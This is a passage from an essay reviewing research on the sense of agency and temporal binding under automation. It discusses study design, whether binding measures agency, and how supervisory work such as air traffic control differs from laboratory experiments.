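### Why more tasks would help more than more people

These intervals describe what would probably happen if researchers repeated the experiment with similar people and the same autopilot panel. They don't account for the possibility that the true effect might be different with another panel or another kind of work.

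Suppose that researchers want to estimate the average effect of automation across many tasks or workplaces. They choose k of them at random and test n different people in each. The true effects vary from task to task with a standard deviation of τ, and individual people vary around the true effect for their task with a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the estimated average is

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

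The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding people to each task reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. For illustration, let τ be 0.3 and σ be 1.

| Design | People in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One task, 13 people | 13 | 0.41 |
| One task, 130 people | 130 | 0.31 |
| One task, 1,300 people | 1,300 | 0.30 |
| Ten tasks, 13 people each | 130 | 0.13 |

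Testing a hundred times as many people on one task reduces the standard error by only about a quarter, and it cannot fall below 0.30 however many people are tested. Spreading 130 people over ten tasks reduces it by more than two thirds.

The advantage of using several tasks depends on τ, which measures how much the effect varies between tasks. If automation had the same effect in every task, τ would be zero, and 130 people would give the same precision on one task as on ten. An experiment with a single task can't measure this variation. The disagreements between laboratory tasks suggest that τ is not negligible, but they don't provide a good estimate of it, because some of them may come from differences in measures or from chance.

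Even a precise average would leave an employer uncertain about her own control room. If the average loss of felt control were 0.5 and the standard deviation between workplaces (τ) were 0.3, about one workplace in twenty would see a gain. If τ were 0.6, about one in five would.

Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2014) analyzed a related problem in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*. Psychologists often use a few faces or words to represent a much larger class. If people's responses depend on which ones they see, statistical power levels off below 100% however many participants the researchers test. Researchers can then raise it further only by adding faces or words.

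In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Yarkoni extends this reasoning to tasks, instructions, experimenters and research sites. He argues that psychologists draw broad conclusions from statistical analyses that apply only to the materials they used, which makes their intervals far too narrow for those conclusions. One of his examples is a replication project on whether describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. Many laboratories took part, but they all showed participants the same video, so the project provided little evidence about other faces. The aircraft experiment has the same limitation. Its interval is appropriate for a claim about one autopilot panel but too narrow for the claim that automation reduces the sense of control.

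Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç disagree in their reply, *There Is No Generalizability Crisis* (2022). They object that nobody can define the full set of tasks that might represent a psychological concept, so it makes no sense to treat the tasks in a study as a sample from that set. They think psychologists can judge how far a finding generalises by testing what their theories predict.

This is a reasonable objection to applying the formula to "all possible tasks", but it is weaker for workplaces, because someone could list the control centres that use a certain type of conflict-detection software and choose ten at random. Testing a theory's predictions also requires new settings, so researchers on either side of the dispute would learn more from a second kind of task than from another hundred people on the first.

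Experimenters choose laboratory tasks in which they expect to see an effect and can measure it. Testing ten such tasks would give a more precise average for laboratory tasks, but if workplaces differ systematically from them, adding more tasks would not remove the error in applying that average to workplaces.

### How large and how stable binding is

Many more people have taken part in studies of the basic binding effect than in studies of automation. In *What Makes Action and Outcome Temporally Close to Each Other*, Tanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2019) combined the results of studies of the basic effect. They found a larger average effect with the Libet clock than with interval estimation, the method more common in studies of automation.

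Recent work with the clock has produced fairly stable results. In *Is the temporal binding effect in the Libet clock-task based in spatial working memory?*, Siebertz and Jansen (2025) preregistered an experiment and analysed data from 104 students. On average, the perceived time of the keypress shifted 18 milliseconds towards the tone, and that of the tone shifted 91 milliseconds towards the keypress. Haggard and colleagues tested nine people in 2002 and found corresponding shifts of 15 and 46 milliseconds. Their keypress shift was close to the later value and their tone shift was about half of it, so small studies don't always overestimate. The procedures also differed, so the gap need not be due to chance.

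The keypress shift had a standard deviation of 34 milliseconds across people, and the tone shift had a standard deviation of about 78 milliseconds, giving standardised effects of 0.53 and 1.17. An experiment with thirteen people would almost certainly detect the tone shift but would miss the keypress shift more than half the time.

Siebertz and Jansen also checked how reliably the clock measures individuals. They randomly split each person's trials in half, calculated the shifts for each half, and correlated the results across people. They repeated this 5,000 times and adjusted for the smaller number of trials in each half. The average correlation was .86 for the keypress and .98 for the tone, where 1 would mean no random error. These correlations are high enough to compare individuals within a session, but they don't show that a person who has a large shift today will have one next month.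 Using binding to detect when an operator is falling out of the loop would require knowing how much it varies from day to day in the same person.

These figures also do not apply to interval estimation. Siebertz and Jansen (2022), in *Diverging implicit measurement of sense of agency using interval estimation and Libet clock*, used both methods with the same people and found evidence that the two methods depend on different processes. The aircraft experiment had only nine estimates per person at each level of automation, compared with 28 trials per condition in the later clock experiment, and how reliably it measured individuals is unknown.

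Results from judged intervals are less settled. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) recruited 210 people online. Participants either pressed a key and saw an on-screen button respond, or watched an on-screen hand press the button. Some participants estimated the delay, and others reproduced it. The seven delays ranged from 200 to 2,600 milliseconds. After excluding people who seemed not to be doing the task properly, the researchers had 136 left, with 26 to 38 in each group.

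Where acting themselves made a significant difference, participants judged the delays as longer, the opposite of the usual binding effect. This happened at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 milliseconds for people who estimated the delay, but only at 200 milliseconds for people who reproduced it.

Silver and colleagues blame part of this on their comparison condition. The on-screen press was instantaneous, so observers saw exactly when the delay began, while people who acted may have counted from when they decided to press or began to move. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against binding itself. But the two methods gave different patterns even though they used the same comparison condition, which is a problem for combining results across studies. The tone experiment by Zanatto and colleagues, for instance, also took place online and used reproduced intervals.

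The bias that Silver and colleagues describe probably doesn't explain the aircraft result. Under full automation, participants judged the delay from a light and a sound instead of from their own keypress. A clearer starting point should have made the delay seem shorter, but they gave the longest estimates in that condition.

Other studies suggest that the size of binding depends on the procedure. *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* reports robust binding in an experiment that varied the speed of the clock hand, and weak evidence that the perceived time of the tone shifted more at the fastest speed than at the slowest. It also describes a direct replication with 40 people to settle the question, and Silver and colleagues count clock speed among the settings that affect binding. In a preregistered experiment, Gutzeit and colleagues reproduced the usual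 effect when people only watched in the comparison condition. In a second experiment, people pressed a key in both conditions but felt responsible for the result in only one, and the difference in binding disappeared.

Acting oneself may contribute only a little to binding. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, a second sample of children and adults again perceived a shorter delay when one event caused another. They were somewhat more likely to give a higher estimate when the experimenter had caused the event than when they had caused it themselves (odds ratio 1.26, or about 0.13 standard deviations by a standard conversion). *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) also concludes that where researchers found an effect of intention on binding, it was rather small. The large effect in the aircraft experiment is hard to reconcile with these results.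 Either people's own part in an action matters much more in a richer task, or something besides agency also lengthened the estimates as automation increased.

An average can also hide people who respond in the opposite way. *Individual differences in the Temporal Binding effect*, a conference abstract by Hemmer and Saad, reports consistent differences between individuals in a reanalysis of ten datasets. Hemmer and Saad then modelled two of the datasets to separate true differences from noise, and concluded that up to 40% of participants had true effects opposite to binding. If 40% of people in general had such effects, they would form a majority in about 23% of random samples of thirteen.

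If 40% of people also responded to automation in the opposite direction, the chance that thirteen randomly chosen people would all respond in the expected direction would be 0.6¹³, or about 0.1%. The similar responses in the aircraft experiment therefore suggest that fewer than 40% of people respond in the opposite direction when levels of automation are compared, at least among laboratory staff doing this task. Controllers might differ more from one another, since some will have used the software for years and others will have just started.

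## Whether the measures capture control

Testing more controllers in more control rooms would help little if the measure captured something other than their sense of control. Berberian and colleagues interpret longer time estimates as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. Other psychologists think that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether the cause is their own action, somebody else's or a machine's. If so, the time estimates in the aircraft experiment may reveal little about agency, and the case that laboratory findings hold in workplaces would depend mostly on the ratings, which also have problems.

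### The case for binding as a measure of agency

The original evidence for binding as a measure of agency came from Haggard and colleagues, who found in 2002 that voluntary keypresses produce binding and involuntary twitches don't. *Beyond the “urge to move”* adds that passive movements don't produce binding either, and that binding is sometimes related to people's explicit judgements of control.

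Binding also seems to vary with the way people operate a machine. Coyle had 19 people trigger a beep by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm, which carried a sensor. The beep always came 250 milliseconds later. After a keypress, it seemed 43 milliseconds closer to the action than it was, compared with 109 milliseconds after a tap on the arm. Coyle concludes that people feel more in control when they use their own skin as the input device. In 2013 he described binding as a robust measure of agency and said there was a scientific consensus on it.

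But a tap on the arm also produces sensations in two places instead of one, and the extra sensation might affect perceived time without affecting agency. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to keep the sensations the same and change only the person's part in the action.

### Evidence that a cause is enough

In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, Buehner (2012) asked participants to predict when an event would occur. One group caused the event themselves, another had a machine cause it, and a baseline group had no causal explanation for it. Both causal groups made earlier predictions than the baseline group and did not differ significantly from each other, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*. Buehner concludes that intentional binding is a special case of causal binding, in which people perceive causes and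 effects as closer together whether or not anyone intended them.

A non-significant difference between two groups is weak evidence that they are the same. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that can provide evidence of no difference in *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). Participants wore a virtual reality headset and saw a virtual hand and a button. In one condition they pressed the button themselves, and the virtual hand moved with their own. In another they kept still and watched the virtual hand press it. In a third the button went down by itself. A tone followed each time, and participants estimated the delay. One of the researchers explains in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) that participants felt a touch on the finger even when only the virtual hand moved, so that condition mainly lacked the intention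 and the feeling of the limb moving.

Binding was equally strong whether participants pressed the button or watched the virtual hand press it, and weaker when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up experiment, participants reported a stronger sense of agency when they had pressed the button themselves. Binding, the supposed measure of agency, had not shown this difference. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses binding to study agency has to show an effect beyond what causation alone would produce.

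Other researchers have moved participants' fingers for them. Several groups, including Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort (2019), found binding after these passive movements, although it was weaker than after voluntary ones. In *No evidence in favour of the existence of ‘intentional’ binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external signals that were about equally predictable. They found no evidence that intention itself strengthened binding.

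The twitches in the 2002 experiment still need explaining, because they also came before a tone but seemed further from it than they were. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on intention. In this model, people expect a certain gap between a cause and its effect, and their perception of the interval shifts towards that gap. The shift shortens the interval if they register a movement promptly, but lengthens it if they register the movement late, because the interval then already seems short. A twitch that catches someone by surprise could therefore seem further from the tone because she noticed it late, not because she felt no control over it.

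### The defenders' reply

In *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?* (2024), Wiesing and Zimmermann repeated the virtual reality experiment three times, with 26 people each time. The delays were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, averaging 467. In the first two experiments, all participants watched the same recorded hand movements. In the third, each participant watched recordings of their own movements, as in the original study.

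| Order of delays | Pressed the button | Watched the virtual hand | Button moved by itself | Bayes factor for pressing v. watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same delay in blocks | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms | 3,194 |
| Random | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms | 9.5 |
| Random, own recorded movements | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms | 4.1 |

Participants' average estimates were 32 to 64 milliseconds shorter when they pressed the button than when they watched, and all three Bayes factors favour a difference. Watching a hand press the button never shortened the estimates compared with watching the button move by itself, and in the first experiment it lengthened them.

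Wiesing and Zimmermann had expected a common error in judging time to explain the original result. People's estimates tend to drift towards the average of the intervals they have recently experienced, which can hide a difference between conditions. They grouped equal delays together to reduce this drift, but the drift was not significantly smaller than with random delays. They now suspect the original study's hand-tracking equipment, which may have recorded movements less precisely. Nobody has tested that explanation, so the conflict between the two sets of results remains.

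The replications are good evidence that a person's own action adds to binding. Wiesing and Zimmermann go further and attribute binding to intention rather than causation, but their design can't show this because the button caused the tone in every condition. Participants who pressed the button also moved and felt themselves move, so the design doesn't separate intention from movement either.

The evidence best supports the view that causation produces much of the binding effect and that acting oneself sometimes adds to it. This doesn't make the aircraft result an artefact. At the three levels with a keypress, causal binding alone would produce equal estimates if participants saw the causal link as equally strong each time, but they may not have. The outcome was a message that the conflict was over, which depended on the heading as well as the keypress, and at two of these levels the machine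 had chosen the heading. Participants could reasonably think that their keypress had caused less of the result at those levels. If so, the estimates measured how strongly they believed they had caused the outcome, which is close to a judgement of agency and not obviously an unreflective feeling.

### Whether binding and ratings agree

If binding and ratings both capture the sense of agency, people with stronger binding might be expected to give higher ratings. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested this with 78 people. Participants either pressed a key and heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds later, or heard two tones separated by one of the same delays. They then held down the space bar for as long as the delay had seemed to last. After each block of keypresses, they rated from 1 to 9 how confident they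 were that they had produced the tones.

Participants reproduced shorter delays after their own keypresses, the usual binding effect. But the strength of binding correlated only weakly with the ratings (.17, .08 and .13 at the three delays), and none of the correlations was significant. With 78 people, a correlation of .13 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.1 to .34, so a weak link is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

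Dewey and Knoblich also tried a second indirect measure, based on people's tendency to hear sounds as quieter when they produce them themselves. Its correlations with binding ranged from .13 to .25 and were not significant either. Two measures of the same feeling should correlate more strongly than that, even if both are imperfect.

Participants could hardly doubt that their keypresses had caused the tones, so differences in their ratings may mostly reflect how people use a nine-point scale. Dewey and Knoblich accept that the measures might agree better in a more ambiguous situation. They also compared people with one another, while Berberian and colleagues compared conditions within each person. Even if one participant always gives higher ratings than another, both might show weaker binding and lower ratings whenever a machine takes over.

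Even within one person, the two measures can respond differently to the same change. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, gave people a period of 50% consistency after a period of either 100% or 0%. When a short break separated the two periods, ratings and binding both shifted away from the earlier experience. Without the break, the effect on ratings reversed but the effect on binding did not. If the same happens at work, a controller whose software changes mode during a shift might rate her control differently depending on whether she had a break first, but her binding would not necessarily differ in the same way.

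#### What the correlation of −0.84 shows

Berberian and colleagues support their use of binding with an average correlation of −0.84 between time estimates and ratings, but they calculated each participant's correlation from only four pairs of numbers, one for each level of automation. With so few pairs, almost anything that changes steadily with automation would correlate strongly with the ratings, as these invented results for one participant show.

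| Level of automation | Rating of agency | Seconds with idle hands | Glances away from the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | 2.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Automatic decision | 2.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Automatic decision and setting | 1.0 | 11 | 4 |
| Full automatic control | 0.3 | 14 | 14 |

The correlation between the ratings and the number of seconds that hands were idle is −0.999. Glances away from the screen hardly change until the last level, yet their correlation with the ratings is −0.84, the same as the average in the aircraft experiment. Neither correlation shows that idle hands or glances measure agency. Any two quantities will have a correlation at least as negative as −0.33 across four levels if one never rises, the other never falls, and each changes at least once.

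Berberian and colleagues' test (t(12) = −28.8) shows that the correlations were reliably different from zero. But they already knew that automation lowered the ratings and lengthened the estimates, so they could expect a negative correlation. A more informative test would check whether, within a single level of automation, participants gave lower ratings on the trials where they gave longer estimates. If they did, the two measures would have something in common besides the automation. The experiment doesn't allow this test because participants gave only one rating at each level.

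### The missing keypress and other effects on time estimates

In the aircraft experiment, the last step in automation also meant that participants started timing from the green light and short sound instead of from their own keypress.

That change alone can affect an estimate. Dewey and Knoblich's participants reproduced longer delays when timing started with a tone instead of their own keypress, although no machine had taken over any of their decisions. In *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012), Desantis, Hughes and Waszak argue that the presence of an action matters and predicting its particular effect does not. On that view, the longest estimates in the aircraft experiment might have been longest only because there was no keypress to time from. The size of any such effect is hard to guess, and a light that people notice late could even make the delay seem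 shorter.

The light and sound also accompanied the participants' own keypresses, so the researchers could have asked participants to estimate the delay from the light at every level of automation. They could also have had participants press a key with no effect under full automation. Either change would make the last step, to full automation, easier to interpret, though some differences between acting and watching would remain. The ratings don't have this problem, and they were also lowest under full automation.

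The three levels with a keypress make a fairer comparison, but participants did different things before pressing the key. A participant who has just chosen and dialled in a heading may still be checking it against the traffic while waiting for the message. People tend to judge a delay as shorter when they pay less attention to it, so inattention alone could shorten the participant's estimates.

Berberian and colleagues found no significant effect of automation at the shortest delay, which they explain by a window of time within which binding occurs. A general change in how people judge time could produce much the same pattern. If participants judged delays to be 70% of their true length when busy and 90% when not, the difference would be 150 milliseconds for a delay of 750, 300 for one of 1,500 and 450 for one of 2,250. It would be easiest to miss at the shortest delay. In Dewey and Knoblich's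 experiment, the difference between acting and listening was also greater at longer delays.

### When people instruct a computer

Didion and colleagues ran two online experiments in which the feeling and the judgement of agency seemed to diverge. The first, with data from 35 people, used a longer chain of events than the game with the moving character. Participants pressed a key, which caused a beep, and then a synthetic voice called out a direction and a square moved that way. In one condition they chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

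Participants estimated one of the three delays on each trial. They underestimated the delay between the keypress and the beep, made no significant error on the delay between the beep and the voice, and overestimated the delay between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction did not affect these estimates. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt less agency the further events were from their own action, and felt none over the final movement.

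The second experiment was the game, which had no beep. Data from 47 people showed binding between the keypress and the voice but not between the voice and the character's movement. Choosing the direction again made no difference to binding and affected only the judgements of agency, which participants gave after every 18 trials. These judgements were low when participants had pressed the space bar, whether they had won or lost points.

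The evidence on the feeling of agency is less clear than this summary suggests. Participants timed the second delay from the computer's voice rather than a keypress, and this different starting event might explain why binding was absent. The delay in the aircraft experiment under full automation also had no keypress at its start.

The researchers also adjusted the estimates before they tested for binding, by removing the effect of each delay's true length and analysing the errors that remained. This adjustment makes the remaining errors average about zero over all the trials. If people give lower estimates for one delay than for the other, one average must then be negative and the other positive, even if both delays seemed shorter than they were. The averages were −42 milliseconds for the delay before the voice and +31 milliseconds for the delay before the movement. The difference is good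 evidence that people timed the two delays differently, but the signs of the averages are a poor basis for saying that people felt agency over one event and none over the other. However, Didion and colleagues report that the unadjusted errors in the first experiment showed a similar pattern.

The judgements are easier to interpret. Participants who pressed the space bar started the movement but mostly denied causing it, so they were probably thinking of its direction. Didion and colleagues say that people judge themselves responsible when their instruction is specific and the outcome is meaningful. Their results support the claim about specific instructions. However, they didn't ask for judgements in the first experiment, where the outcome hardly mattered, so we can't tell what difference a meaningful outcome made.

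### Which kind of agency a workplace claim is about

A controller who selects a heading for the software to send resembles the participants who chose a direction. One who clicks "accept" on a proposed heading falls between them and those who pressed the space bar, because she didn't choose the heading but knows what it is and can reject it. Both controllers might show little binding between their action and the aircraft's turn, yet give quite different answers when asked whether they caused it.

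Pilots who say in an interview that automation has left them with less control are reporting a judgement. Judgements also matter most to an employer who wants staff to take responsibility for what the software does on their instructions. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers of such systems encourage people to stop and reflect on their part in the outcome, since designers can't rely on a feeling of agency to prompt that reflection.

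Berberian and colleagues conjecture that operators drift out of the loop because their sense of agency weakens. This conjecture seems to be more about the feeling of control. An operator might lose touch with the system gradually and notice only when something goes wrong, so a rating taken beforehand could miss the change. Ratings alone would then not be enough to test the conjecture, and binding alone would not be enough to support a claim about responsibility. If a study reports only that operators "lost their sense of control", readers have to guess which claim it supports.

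### Measuring agency during a shift

Even if binding measures agency, interval estimation is poorly suited to a working shift because many operators act too rarely. Suppose a controller gives six comparable commands an hour and researchers want 28 estimates in each of two conditions, as many as in a recent clock experiment. Collecting all 56 would take about 9.3 hours of her work, during which traffic, fatigue and weather would all change.

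Delays in air traffic control are also too long for measuring binding. Experimenters have found binding at gaps of up to 4 seconds, but an aircraft may take minutes to clear a conflict after it starts to turn. The interval could end when the pilot confirms the instruction, the aircraft begins to turn, the warning disappears or the two aircraft pass each other. A controller could give a different estimate for each, and there is no rule for deciding which estimate reflects her sense of control.

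Estimating delays would also interfere with the work. To judge a delay well, a worker has to know beforehand that someone will ask about it and pay attention to the time, which takes her attention away from the traffic. Researchers could ask only in quiet periods, but then they would learn nothing about the busy ones.

A supervisor also could not use binding to check on one operator, because an operator might feel fully in control and still show a shift in the unexpected direction. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, reports that 15 of 35 people in a pilot study and 11 of 20 in a public dataset had an average shift in that direction for either the action or its outcome.

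Physiological measures would not require operators to answer questions. One candidate is the weaker brain response to errors that Pagliari and colleagues link to a reduced sense of agency. Researchers usually have to record this response through electrodes on the scalp and average it over many similar errors, which operators seldom make. Tiredness or boredom, both likely on a quiet shift, could also weaken the response. Researchers using brain measures would still have to choose between measuring the feeling of agency and the judgement of it. Dewey and Knoblich describe a study in which one brain response was weaker for tones that people had produced themselves, but a different response varied with their explicit judgements of agency.

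More direct recordings are even less practical. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) links activity in one participant's motor cortex to the moment that person became aware of intending to move. But a supervisor who watches software send a heading may not intend any movement.

Questionnaires are easy to give out at the end of a shift, but many of them measure something more general than the feeling of having caused a particular event. *The Sense of Agency Scale* measures consciously perceived control over one's mind, body and immediate surroundings. In Dewey and Knoblich's study, scores on a questionnaire about control over events in one's life were practically uncorrelated with ratings of agency over the tones (−.005 and .02). A general questionnaire could help researchers check whether two groups of operators differed to begin with, but it would be a poor way to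 find out whether new software had changed how much controllers felt they had caused an aircraft to turn.

Ratings of particular events are the most practical measure for most workplaces. They take a few seconds, work for any delay between action and outcome, and let the researcher specify the outcome. But people may give the answer they think the researcher expects, or revise their view of an event once they know how it ended. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites work in which good outcomes raised explicit ratings of agency more consistently than they affected indirect measures. A controller might therefore report more control after a quiet shift than after a difficult one in which she did much more herself.

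Ratings may also only describe who did what. Berberian and colleagues note that their participants' ratings matched who had actually acted, as expected. A controller who knows that the software sent the heading may answer 0 because that is accurate, even if she followed events closely and was ready to step in. Researchers could ask her separately who carried out the action, how far she felt she had caused the outcome, and whether she could have changed it. This would at least show when her three answers differed.

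## How supervisory work differs from the experiments

The participants in the aircraft experiment dealt with one conflict after another, alone and in a single session, and a bad choice would have hurt nobody. A controller's shift differs in almost every respect. But a difference affects whether the experiment's result applies to controllers only if it changes how much less in control people feel when a machine takes over more of the work.

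Suppose novices rate their control at 2.5 out of 3 when they choose a heading and at 1.5 when they accept the machine's choice, a loss of 1.0. If fear lowers both ratings by 0.5 in a real emergency, the loss is still 1.0. If strict procedures instead lower only the first rating, to 1.8, the loss shrinks to 0.3. Most of the relevant experiments varied orders, partners or outcomes without also varying automation, so the predictions below extrapolate somewhat from the data. The predictions about practice, delays and quiet periods rest mainly on reasoning.

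| Difference | Aircraft experiment | Supervisory work | Predicted loss of felt control, compared with the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and procedures | Free choice of heading at the lowest level | Rules often fix the response | Smaller |
| Training | No flying expertise | Years of training | Smaller, or about the same if training stresses responsibility |
| Practice with one system | One session at four levels | Months at one level | Smaller |
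| Crews | Alone | Shared work | Smaller, unless software replaces a colleague |
| Consequences | None outside the simulation | Damage, injury, blame | Slightly larger after failures, slightly smaller after successes |
| Delay before the effect | 0.75 to 2.25 seconds | Often minutes | Unclear |
| Quiet periods | A conflict in every trial | Hours without any action | Larger over a whole shift |

### Orders, procedures and legal responsibility

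Like someone obeying an order, an operator who has to follow a procedure performs an action that another person has chosen. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, had pairs of volunteers take turns as "agent" and "victim". On each trial the agent pressed one of two keys. One earned her extra money by taking it from the victim or, in a second group, by giving the victim a painful electric shock. The other earned her nothing and did the victim no harm. A tone followed either key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and she estimated the delay. She chose freely in one condition, and in the other the experimenter stood next to her and told her which key to press.

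The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when agents chose freely and 437 when they obeyed. In a second experiment, which used only shocks, the averages were 366 and 424.5. Orders lengthened the estimates whether or not the agent did any harm on a given trial, so distress at a particular shock can't explain the difference. Participants in the second experiment also rated how responsible they had felt, averaging 87% for free choices and 35% under orders.

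The spoken order was an extra event before the keypress, which alone might have affected people's timing. A follow-up, *Only giving orders?* (2018), found the effect again in a design meant to rule this out. It also tested the people who gave the orders, whose position is closer to that of someone instructing a machine. They too showed less agency than people who acted for themselves. In the second experiment they gave their orders through a keyboard, so the lack of a keypress was unlikely to explain their reduced agency.

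If a procedure already settles what an operator must do, software that makes the same choice removes little of her freedom, so her sense of control should fall less than it does in the laboratory. This is consistent with an experiment that Pagliari and colleagues describe, in which people felt the most agency when they had the most actions to choose from and the least when they had only one.

But an operator may regard a procedure as her own plan, especially if she has practised it for years and agrees with it. Wen and colleagues describe a study in which one person decided and another followed. Both felt strong agency when they shared an intention, but the follower's agency fell when their intentions conflicted. Procedures are therefore likely to reduce the loss most when operators follow rules they don't believe in.

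Legal responsibility probably counteracts this. An operator who will have to answer for the result has a reason to treat her approval as a real decision, even when a rule requires it. Caspar and colleagues' experiments can't test this, because their participants had agreed to the shocks in advance and faced no comparable liability. The closest evidence comes from people trained to be accountable.

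### Training

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) gave the shock task to members of the Belgian armed forces. Their first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The researchers converted each person's time estimates to standard scores, on which 0 is that person's average and negative scores mean shorter estimates. The civilians averaged −0.17 when they chose freely and 0.11 under orders. Among the cadets, orders made no significant difference, and a Bayes factor favoured no effect by about four to one.

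The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. Only the senior cadets showed the same effect of orders as civilians, with averages of −0.13 and 0.09. Caspar and colleagues suggest that regularly following orders makes people's own decisions feel more like obedience, and that training officers to be accountable reverses this.

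The timing of the tests weakens that interpretation, because the first group of cadets had only just begun their training and military life had hardly had time to change them. Personality traits didn't explain the result, but age or setting might, because the cadets were about three years younger than the civilians and each group did the task at its own institution.

The standard scores also remove each person's overall level, so a cadet could feel more agency than any civilian, with or without orders, and still score close to 0 in both conditions. The data therefore show that orders made less difference to junior cadets, but they only weakly support the claim that these cadets had less agency in general.

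The case for officer training is somewhat better. Junior cadets who stayed in the military showed less agency than those who left, which makes it less likely that senior cadets have a strong sense of agency only because cadets with a weaker one dropped out. Still, senior cadets had far more education than privates, and nobody followed the same people over time. A second measure, the brain's response to the tone, gave a different pattern, with orders weakening the response in junior cadets but not significantly in senior cadets.

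The content of operators' training probably matters more than its length. People who feel about the same control whether they choose or obey may also feel little change when software chooses for them. Operators who are told in training that they are in charge may lose about as much of their sense of control as novices do. Training could also affect how it feels to overrule a system. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), officer cadets showed a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even when they did so to benefit someone else.

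### Months of practice with one system

Participants in the aircraft experiment worked at all four levels of automation in one session. Ma and colleagues found that recent experience can push ratings of agency in the opposite direction, so participants who had just been setting headings by hand may have felt especially passive under full automation. A controller who has worked at one level for months has no such contrast, except perhaps in the weeks after an upgrade, so the loss of agency should be smaller at work.

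Practice also makes a controller more likely to have the right heading in mind before the software proposes it, which on Wegner's account should strengthen her sense of having caused the turn. But practice also makes manual work easier, and Pagliari and colleagues suggest that people feel more agency when an action is easy to select. If so, an expert who sets headings fluently has more felt control to lose to automation than a novice who hesitates.

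The order in which people learn to work alone and with automation may affect their sense of agency. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment on learning a new movement skill. People who first learned it alone kept their sense of agency when they began to share control with a partner. People who first performed it with a partner felt much more agency when they later performed it alone. If machines have the same effect as human partners, air traffic controllers who learned to separate aircraft by hand will lose little of their sense of agency when software is introduced. Those who have only worked with the software may not notice that they feel less agency until they have to work without it.

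### Crews

*The sense of agency in joint action* (Loehr, 2022) distinguishes individual from collective agency. For example, two people carrying a couch across a room can each feel that they moved their own end and also that they moved the couch together. The aircraft experiment measured only individual agency. In a crew, each member's individual share of agency is smaller from the start, so automation can reduce it less.

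Hierarchy within the crew may further reduce the sense of control. In an experiment by Pfister and colleagues, which Didion and colleagues describe, a leader pressed a button, a follower responded by pressing another, and a final event followed. The leader showed binding to the follower's action, but neither showed binding to the final event. A shift supervisor who tells a colleague to open a valve may therefore feel little control over the result, even in a plant without automation.

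Replacing a colleague with software can change people's sense of control. In Obhi and Hall's *Sense of agency and intentional binding in joint action* (2011), one person started an action and a partner joined in as quickly as possible. Only the person who started it reported a reliable feeling of agency over the tone that followed, but both showed equally strong binding. According to Didion and colleagues, the same researchers did not find this binding when they used a computer as the partner in *Sense of agency in joint action* (2011). Participants did claim to have caused the outcome when the researchers told them that they had. Le and colleagues (2026) cite a 2019 study in which people felt agency over a human partner's actions but not over a computer's.

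Obhi and Hall propose that two people acting together form a "we" that both experience as the agent. In *Sense of agency in joint action: a critical review of we-agency* (2024), Le Besnerais, Moore, Berberian and colleagues consider the evidence for this too thin and recommend giving up the idea. Causal binding could explain the second person's result without a "we", since she also saw one event cause another. However, it would not explain why having a computer as a partner makes a difference.

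If the contrast between people and computers is real, a controller may lose a shared sense of agency when software replaces a colleague, a loss the aircraft experiment could not have detected. It might be easier to find in ratings than in time estimates. Zapparoli, Paulesu and colleagues (2022) conclude from a meta-analysis of joint action that contextual cues mainly affect people's explicit judgements and leave the implicit feeling unchanged.

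### Good and bad outcomes

In 2013, Yoshie and Haggard had people press a key that produced either cheers and laughter or screams and retching. The unpleasant sounds weakened binding, with a standardised effect of 0.77. One explanation is that people take credit for good results and distance themselves from bad ones. If so, automation would make it easier for operators to distance themselves by giving them something else to blame, and should reduce their sense of control more after failures than after successes.

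However, the original effect may not be reliable. Moreton, Callan and Hughes (2017), in *How much does emotional valence of action outcomes affect temporal binding?*, repeated the experiment with the same sounds and 24 people. Binding was 280 milliseconds with pleasant sounds and 235 with unpleasant ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −33 to 125 milliseconds, so there may be no effect. They also ran two online experiments with interval estimation, in which 80 people saw emoticons and 89 saw photographs of faces. They found no effect in either, although a separate group had rated the unhappy pictures as more negative than the unpleasant sounds.

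Studies that did find effects disagree about when they occur. *It's Not My Fault* (Takahata and colleagues, 2012) found weaker binding for financial losses that participants could not foresee. *Effects of emotional valence on sense of agency require a predictive model* (Yoshie and Haggard, 2017) found an effect only when people could predict whether the outcome would be good or bad. *Emotional valence, sense of agency and responsibility* (2016) found that good outcomes strengthened one component of agency, but only when they were unexpected. An operator may foresee a failure or be surprised by it, and these results don't show which would affect her sense of control more.

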